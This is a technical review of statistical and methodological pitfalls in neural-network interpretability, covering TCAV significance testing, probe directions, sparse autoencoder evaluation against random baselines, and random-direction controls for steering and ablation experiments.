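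A meaningless concept shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst uses 30 random photographs as the "concept" and 30 new random photographs as the comparison in each run. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the vector be the difference in means, and let the gradient be the same for every zebra photograph. The sensitivity in run *j* then has the same sign as

*a* − *bⱼ*

where *a* is the average score of the 30 "concept" photographs along the gradient and *bⱼ* is the same average for the comparison batch. Both come from the same distribution, so in any single run the sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative. But *a* stays the same in all 500 runs. If it happens to be one standard deviation above its expected value, the sensitivity is positive in about 84% of runs, and the average TCAV score is 0.84.

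In this example, the average score of a meaningless concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, the t-test rejects 0.5 whenever the average is more than about 0.05 away from it, so the false positive rate is about 90% instead of 2.5%. Extra runs raise the rate, because they shrink the standard error without changing *a*. In a real network the gradient varies between photographs, so the rate would be different, but the runs would still share the same concept photographs.

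A better test is to repeat the whole procedure for many fake concepts, each a new random set of 30 photographs, and rank the real concept's average score among theirs. Each fake concept counts as one null draw, no matter how many runs went into its average.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses RCAV, a related method from 2020 whose significance test compares sensitivity to the concept with sensitivity to random directions. This test is closer to what TCAV needs, though its strictness depends on how the researcher draws the random directions.

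The test also corrects for too few comparisons. Kim and colleagues divided the significance threshold by two, however many concepts they tested. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, many of them at ten layers of one network. Testing three textures at ten layers makes 30 tests for a single class, which would require a threshold of 0.0017 rather than 0.025 to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. They describe the correction as controlling the false discovery rate, but a Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate. Dividing by the right number wouldn't fix the test, because its p-values are too small before any correction.

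### Scores that more data does not stabilise

Concept activation vectors vary with the choice of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that this variance falls in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* random examples, and found the same pattern with images, text, tables and multimodal data. The variance of the sensitivities falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all.

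The difference arises because the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is zero, using 100 times as many random photographs might shrink a typical estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 in magnitude, but the estimate would still be positive half the time and would then count fully toward the score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis might give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over *s* runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/*s*.

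Their analysis holds the concept examples fixed, so it leaves out the variation that caused the false positives in the 30-photograph example. That variation may well be the larger problem, because random images are easy to collect in large numbers, while a typical concept has only about 50 examples in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats both sets of examples as random and replaces the 0-or-1 score for each sensitivity *S* with a graded one, Φ(*αS*). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how steeply it rises. With *α* = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 score 0.54 and 0.46, instead of 1 and 0. A neutral concept's TCAV score then settles near 0.5 as the estimate improves.

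Schnoor and colleagues also argue against splitting the data over many runs. With a fixed number of images, more runs mean fewer images per run, so each vector is noisier. Under their Gaussian assumptions, a single vector trained on all the images can match the multi-run score on average, with no more variance, given the right *α*. Using a single vector also keeps researchers from treating 500 runs as a sample size of 500.

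### Classifier weights and the concept's own direction

TCAV can give the wrong answer even with unlimited photographs, because it takes its step along the probe's weights. As the first section explained, those weights generally differ from the difference in means, since a probe also uses dimensions that help it cancel noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affects concept activation vectors.

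A variant of one of their toy examples has activations with two entries. Stripes raise the first entry by 1 and leave the second alone, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). Noise unrelated to stripes, with a standard deviation of 1, runs along the direction (0.87, −0.5), and there is a little more noise, with a variance of 0.1, in every direction. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to

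Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (0.32, 0.39)

which is 51 degrees away from the concept's direction. As a detector, it is clearly better. It ranks a random striped photograph above a random plain one 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the direction (1, 0).

Now suppose the network's zebra score is the first entry minus the second. Adding stripes to a photograph raises the score by 1, but a step of length one along the classifier's weights lowers it by 0.15. The correct TCAV score is 1, but the classifier's weights give 0. None of the nulls based on random photographs or shuffled labels would detect this error, because the classifier does separate the photographs, and with enough data nearly all of the 500 runs would give the same wrong sign.

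Pahde and colleagues also tested real image classifiers in cases where they could add or remove the concept themselves. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the parts of computer-generated birds. They took the change in an image's activation when they added the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were, but the weights generally separated the images better.

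The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because that method estimates exactly the kind of change that Pahde and colleagues used as the ground truth. That change is still the right standard for TCAV, which is supposed to predict what happens when the concept changes. Outside such controlled datasets, though, photographs with the concept often differ from those without it in other ways, and the difference in means includes those differences too.

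Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore assign two directions to each concept. The decoding direction detects whether and where the concept is present in an image, and the encoding direction is the direction the activation moves when the concept changes. In the toy example, the decoding direction is (0.32, 0.39) and the encoding direction is (1, 0). A paper that reports "the direction for stripes" should specify which one, because high probe accuracy supports a claim about the decoding direction, but a claim about controlling the concept requires the encoding direction.

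### Correctness or self-judgement

A language model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so a probe for truth or correctness that separates right answers from wrong ones may instead be tracking the model's own judgement of its answers. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with cases in which the model misjudged its answer.

Lu had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character. Each model gave eight answers per question. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu analysed only pairs for which both judgements were confident. The test cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

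The first direction used only the correctness labels and was the mean activation for right answers minus the mean for wrong ones. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model was asked for its opinion. Lu computed the direction on mathematics and tested it on films, then did the reverse, for a total of eight tests across four models. In all eight, the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87. A direction that tracked correctness would have given AUCs below 0.5.

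Lu then computed separate directions for self-judgement and correctness, averaging each over both values of the other variable. In the new domain, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's opinion with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUCs from 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing. The two labels are opposites in these cases, so a direction that predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.17 predicts self-judgement with an AUC of 0.83. The correctness direction did carry some information about correctness. Across all answers, including those where the labels agreed, its scores rose with correctness when self-judgement was held constant, but they rose more with self-judgement.

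The sample includes only questions that a model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and judged confidently each time. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often a correctness probe would mislead someone in ordinary use.

Lu also compared the gap between the two AUCs with 100 label shuffles and 100 pairs of random directions in each of the eight tests. No null draw matched the real gap, so all 16 p-values were 0.010 (1/101), the smallest value that 100 draws can give. The gaps still differed widely in how far they were from the null. For Qwen2.5-14B, going from films to mathematics, the gap was 0.566, roughly 23 standard deviations from the null average, and 95% of the random directions gave values between −0.05 and 0.05. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.138, roughly 4 standard deviations from the null average, with random values between −0.08 and 0.05.

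With 100 draws, even the gap of 0.566 could not survive a Bonferroni correction for 16 comparisons, because the smallest possible corrected p-value is 16/101, or about 0.16. Lu would have needed at least 319 draws per comparison to reach 0.05. This limit comes from the number of draws and doesn't show that the effect is weak. Once the activations are saved, more draws take little compute.

Shuffling the labels removes their link to both correctness and self-judgement. If the two usually agree, a direction that tracks only self-judgement can outperform every shuffled-label baseline. More shuffles would therefore not have shown which of the two the correctness direction tracked. Lu could distinguish them only by testing answers on which correctness and self-judgement disagreed.

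## Evidence from the examples that activate a neuron or latent

Researchers usually name a neuron or latent after what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found common themes among these inputs in BERT as often for random directions as for neurons. Researchers studying image networks had already disagreed over a similar comparison.

### Random directions in image networks

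Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched a set of test images for those that maximised

⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩

Here φ(*x*) is the activation of image *x* at one layer, and the brackets mean the inner product. To study a single neuron, or unit, they set *v* to 1 in that unit's entry and 0 elsewhere. They then tried random directions for *v*, using both a network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both networks, the top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the top images for a unit. They concluded that the meaning lay in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

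They judged the resemblance by eye and described each pattern after seeing the images. Some descriptions were flexible, such as a unit sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". They also acknowledged that you can't tell from the top images how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead fixed the list of concepts in advance. They used the Broden images, in which people had marked most concepts pixel by pixel, and compared every unit with 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations, and counted the unit as active wherever it was above that level. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU):

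IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where either is true)

A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept also covers 0.5% of the image area, a unit passes when only about 8% of its active area falls on the concept. That is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Bau and colleagues found that networks kept the same ranking at other thresholds.

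They applied this test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They then multiplied the activations by a random rotation matrix and counted the detectors again. The rotated layer had 80% fewer. With partial rotations, the count fell as the rotation grew. Rotation doesn't remove information, so if concepts appeared equally often in every direction, rotating the layer would have changed which concepts its units detected but not how many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the paper, repeats the test on a second network and again finds a significant drop.

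The two groups disagreed because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues accepted any theme that a viewer could find in a few top images. Bau and colleagues required a match with a listed concept across the whole top 0.5%, using IoU, which penalises both false alarms and misses. A random direction in this layer mixes all 256 units, with a typical weight of 1/16 each. Its few highest scores may come from similar images that activate several units at once, while the rest of its top 0.5% comes from many kinds of image. So the top images for a random direction can share a theme even though the direction doesn't reliably detect any concept.

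Bau's result is better evidence about units in general than about any one unit. The rotated layer still had a fifth as many detectors as the original, so finding one unit that detects lamps doesn't show that the network gave lamps their own unit. How well concepts align with units also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same. Language models differ from AlexNet in many more ways than that, and Bolukbasi's random directions did as well as neurons.

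### How auto-interpretability scoring works

To label a latent, a language model reads passages that activate it and writes a short description, such as "terms for measurements". A language model that sees only this description and some new passages then predicts where the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

There are three common ways to do the second stage:

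- In simulation scoring, the language model estimates the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection scoring, it decides which passages contain any token that activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI, which released an open-source version of the procedure, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents from the small language model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

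A high score means that the description predicts the latent's activity in the test passages. These passages usually contain a far higher share of active examples than ordinary text does, so the score doesn't measure the rate of false alarms in ordinary use. A latent that is active on a single word is the easiest to describe. Given the description "the word *trainers*", a language model will make almost no mistakes in predicting when the latent is active. But such a latent requires only that the network can tell words apart, which even an untrained network can do.

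### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries, and 32 latents could be active at once. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. The table shows their five networks and the results for the largest model.

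| Network | Layer weights | Token embeddings | Fuzzing score | Spread over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained | Overlaps with trained | Low |
| Re-randomised throughout | As above | Random, but fixed for each token | Overlaps with trained | Low |
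| Step 0 | As they were before training | Random, but fixed for each token | Overlaps with trained | Low |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Near chance | High |

The noise control scores near chance even though its weights are trained. The random networks score about as well as the trained network, so training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The score depends heavily on whether a token has the same embedding each time it occurs.

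The random networks did relatively badly at the smallest model sizes, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Overlap also doesn't prove that two scores are equal. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed.

The auto-interpretability score also varied little with the quality of the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders with only twice as many latents as activation entries and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately than the standard autoencoders did, but their scores were similar.

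The last column of the table is a measure that did separate the trained network from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated *pₜ*, the share of its total activation that fell on token *t*. They then computed the entropy,

*H* = −Σₜ *pₜ* log *pₜ*

which is zero if the latent is active on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

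Entropy alone can't identify meaningful latents, since the noise control also had high entropy. The trained network differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high score. In the random networks, latents active on more kinds of token generally had worse descriptions. Entropy also doesn't reliably show whether a latent depends on context. A latent that is active on "the" only in mathematical text depends on context but has zero entropy. A latent for "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" has higher entropy but may respond only to spelling.

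A random network could even have a higher average score than a trained one. If descriptions of single-token latents average 0.95 and descriptions of more abstract latents average 0.80, a random network with only single-token latents averages 0.95, while a trained network with equal numbers of both averages 0.88.

The descriptions can make a random network look more sophisticated than it is. In one fully re-randomised network, the top three passages for a latent mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark, and the latent was active on "Stark" every time. The language model described it as detecting nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone reading only that description might conclude that a network with random weights had a concept of authority. The language model also described a latent that was active on "small" as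 detecting words about size.

### Replies and contrary results

Heap and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on one-layer transformers in which auto-interpretability scores differed clearly between trained and random networks. They suggest that this fits their own finding that the gap is larger in small models.

They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their explanation is that concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse autoencoder, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare. The choice of test probably matters too. A latent that only recognises the latest move can't detect whether there is a knight on a particular square, because that depends on all the moves so far, but a latent that only recognises a word can still get an excellent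 auto-interpretability score.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people argued that the problem lay in the evaluation. One pointed out that the sampled latents from the random networks were all single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. Others noted that Anthropic had tried random weights in its first sparse autoencoder paper, in 2023. That experiment produced many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that the researchers couldn't make much sense of.

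The objection is correct, and Heap's results on entropy support it. But it also implies the main point, that a high average score can come entirely from latents that require no learning. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Its title at ICLR 2026 was *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which is closer to what the experiments show.

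### Recovering features from synthetic data

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

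When all 3,200 features were equally common, two popular kinds of autoencoder, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each recovered three of them but still explained 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), with 71% of the variance explained. So an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

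The features BatchTopK did find were real, since there is practically no chance that any of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would come within a cosine of 0.8 of any true feature. Most of them were also among the most common features. If BatchTopK had recovered exactly the most common 9%, they would account for about 59% of all feature activity in the data, which makes the 71% less surprising.

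The task is also harder than the real one in at least one way, because inactive features are more easily mistaken for active ones. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1 with each other. With 20 features active at strength 1, the activation's score on an inactive feature is therefore noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Roughly 40 inactive features will score above 1, along with about ten of the active ones. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 features and 160 active at once, about five inactive features and 80 active ones would score above 1 by the same calculation.

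But the difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a fourth kind of autoencoder, TopK, recovered many more features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested all four kinds on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, which real networks probably also have. With 20 latents active, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, although each explained at least 77% of the variance.

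### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder also keeps its random directions, so only the decoder and the activation thresholds can change. The soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

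They trained these on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B. In their headline comparison, the frozen versions scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen versions' scores for auto-interpretability and causal editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, and their probing score came from the frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

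| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on them. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many latents, some will align with any concept by chance. The activations do contain information about the concept, and a random direction can pick some of it up, so this doesn't make the result a false positive. But it does make finding a latent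 for sentiment, say, weak evidence that the autoencoder isolated a feature for sentiment.

The causal editing test replaces some of the latent activations for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 was only a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's, the frozen encoder's was about two-thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder's was equal to it.

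This also undermines the editing results for the other layers. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the frozen ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are close mainly because none of the autoencoders could edit the model. In Llama-3-8B, one JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

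"Match" is therefore too strong a word for many of these comparisons. In Korznikov's significance tests, which used three training runs of each version, the fully trained autoencoder beat the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the tests could easily have missed a real difference in the remaining 19. However, many of the statistically significant gaps in probing with one latent were small.

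To test auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents from up to 15 of its top passages, then judge 50 passages that activated it and 50 that didn't. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder both have a freely trained encoder, so their scores don't show how random activation patterns would do. The version with a frozen encoder provides that baseline, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

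A latent in the frozen encoder is a random direction with a threshold, much like the random directions that Szegedy and colleagues studied in 2013. Korznikov and colleagues found that the best latents from their frozen and soft-frozen versions responded to themes such as words expressing kindness, future events and deadlines, and sports team names. A few latents with clear themes are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

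### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder gave the closest match to full training on two of the three headline measures. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it seems to. Let *u* be a latent's random starting direction and *v* any direction at right angles to it. The constraint allows the decoder direction to become

*w* = 0.8*u* + 0.6*v*

This vector has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine with *v* is 0.6. Training can set *v* freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is 29 standard deviations above the mean of zero.

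Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the probability that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for an exact match, but a latent that starts at right angles to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the latent that starts closest to the feature can reach about 0.67.

Several latents together can match *v* more closely than any one of them. If 20 latents each have a component of 0.6 along *v*, their random parts mostly cancel, and the sum of their directions has a cosine of about 0.96 with *v*. This matters for causal editing because the test learns which latents to swap and can swap many at once.

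In a later version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues tightened the constraint to see whether the scores would fall. The last row of the table adds the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from covariance-matched random directions, which explained more variance.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest component at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
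| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues point to the first three rows, where probing and editing scores change little, as evidence that these scores don't depend on learned directions. The last row suggests that the editing score does. Removing the decoder's last 18 degrees of movement lowers that score from 0.681 to 0.562, a loss of two-thirds of its advantage over doing nothing. Explained variance also falls sharply. The small learned component therefore accounted for much of the performance, and the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a constrained autoencoder than as a random baseline.

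The objection doesn't apply to probing, where the fully frozen decoder did as well as any of the soft-frozen ones. The probing score is therefore insensitive to whether the decoder directions are learned.

### Bad metrics and bad features

These overlapping scores are evidence against the metrics, but they don't show that the latents are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues at first concluded more broadly that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract concludes only that current metrics are not enough to certify that features are meaningful.

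TopK was by far the best at recovering known features in synthetic data, but on real activations its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data. Another possible explanation is that TopK does find more real features but the metrics can't detect them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because those metrics are the only measure of success on real activations.

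Some of the metrics also have simpler faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite and the source of Korznikov's probing test. The checks included rerunning each metric on the same autoencoder with a different random seed and testing whether it tracked the ground truth on synthetic data. Two metrics failed more than one check at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them.

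Training an autoencoder twice gives more direct evidence about its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed that set an autoencoder's initial weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. That is far more than chance would give, but most of the features still depended on the seed.

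*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of decoder directions from different training seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries. When training compute was too limited, reconstruction of the activations could appear to have stopped improving while the decoder directions were still within 1.5% of the similarity expected by chance.

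A latent that appears with only one seed may still have an accurate label, because there may be several good ways to divide up the same activations. But the label then describes one autoencoder's division, and calling the latent a feature of the network requires more evidence. To test a sarcasm latent, for example, a researcher could retrain the autoencoder with a few more seeds and also train it on a re-initialised copy of the network. If the latent reappeared with the new seeds but not with the re-initialised network, that would be much better evidence of a learned feature than a high auto-interpretability score. If it reappeared in both, it would probably be responding to particular words.

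## Evidence from steering and ablation

Steering is the usual test of whether a direction controls a model's behaviour, and ablation is the usual test of whether the model uses that direction. Both tests need a comparison with other directions, because a large enough change to the activations along almost any direction disrupts a model, and some of those disruptions will raise or lower the behaviour under study by chance.

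### What one random direction can do

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo-3.1-32B write stories and trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning a change in the relations between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction, along the opposite direction, and along one random direction perpendicular to the probe's. Another language model labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of social events relative to no steering.

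| Steering | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction | −6.6 | −7.8 |

Strength counts standard deviations of ordinary activations' scores on the probe's direction, so even 16 is far outside the normal range.

The random direction lowered the share of social events by about a quarter as much as deliberate steering did. Its p-values compared with no steering were 0.0072 and 0.0036, so someone who had tried only this direction could have reported that it suppresses social events. Those p-values come from comparing stories, so they support the claim that this direction would lower the share in other stories too, but they don't show what a second random direction would do. A test of whether the probe's direction is special has only one null draw, the single random direction, so its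 smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that one random direction is a limited control.

The better evidence is that steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. This check failed in a pilot with a Gemma model, although its probe predicted social events about as well. At strength 8, steering towards social events lowered their share by 11.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 13.9. Most of these stories had degenerated (22 of 30 and 29 of 30, respectively). If the pilot had tested only steering away, the result would have looked like successful control.

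### Equal length is not an equal dose

Jung and colleagues gave the random vector the same length as the probe's vector, which is the usual way to make the comparison fair. But later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two steering vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by very different amounts.

Luo and colleagues instead equalise the disruption, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, *p*, and with steering, *q*:

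KL = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log[*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *t*. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. They measure off-target effects by averaging the divergence over prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and call this average κ. For each direction *v*, they then search for a multiplier *c* that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11. A divergence of 0.1 is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 71% of the time.

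A short derivation shows what this equalises. At *c* = 0 the divergence is zero, and it can never be negative, so it is at a minimum there and its slope is zero. For small pushes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

κ ≈ ½*c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. The behaviour score *s*, on the other hand, changes in proportion to *c*:

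Δ*s* ≈ *c* (*v* · ∇*s*)

Solving the first equation for *c* and substituting it into the second gives

Δ*s* ≈ √(2κ) × (*v* · ∇*s*) / √(*v*ᵀ*Fv*)

When κ is the same for every direction, directions differ only in the fraction, which measures how far a direction moves the behaviour for a given amount of general disruption.

If *v*ᵀ*Fv* is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another, setting *c* = 0.2 for both gives κ = 0.08 for the first and 0.0008 for the second, a hundredfold difference. Reaching κ = 0.1 requires *c* = 0.22 for the first and *c* = 2.24 for the second.

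Matching on KL can also make null directions more effective. Let *u* be the real steering direction, and let a null direction be 0.3*u* + 0.95*w*, where *w* has no effect on the output. The null direction's cosine with *u* is 0.3. Because *w* contributes nothing to the KL, the search scales the null direction up by an extra factor of 3.3, which restores the full component along *u*. The null direction then has the same effect as the real one. This comparison is fair if the claim is about behaviour per unit of disruption, but the test can't single out *u*.

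### Three nulls for one steering direction

Luo and colleagues applied this method to a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They built the direction by contrastive activation addition, which averages the activation differences between paired texts with and without the behaviour and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. They measured the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer over the alternative, in log-odds, averaged over 128 questions. Adding the real direction raised this score by 4.23, and adding its negation lowered it by 3.90.

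They compared this with 320 directions from each of three nulls. Because they had saved the random seeds, they could later reconstruct each null direction and compute its cosine with the real one.

| | Isotropic | Principal subspace | Sign-randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95th percentile of the effect | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Draws that matched or beat 4.23 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.0156 |
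| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share of cosines above 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

The corrected p-values come from Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and keeps them in the same order. At the 0.01 threshold, which was fixed in advance, the real direction beat isotropic and principal-subspace directions but not sign-randomised ones. It would have beaten all three at a threshold of 0.05.

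The direction also failed a test of whether steering backfires on some questions. The test used the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.50, and the corrected p-values were between 0.79 and 0.97. Luo and colleagues had not measured the test's power, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it. A weak random direction may do well on such a test because it changes little.

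Random isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real effect of 4.23. If effects were proportional to the push, this average would be close to zero, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their effects would cancel. Some of the rise must therefore come from general disruption. However, subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 does not give the true effect. If every push added 1.12 regardless of direction, the directional part would be 3.11, and the opposite direction would have lowered the score by 1.99 rather than the observed 3.90.

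The 960 directions also show how the effect depends on the cosine with the real direction.

| Average cosine | Directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
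| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real direction) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

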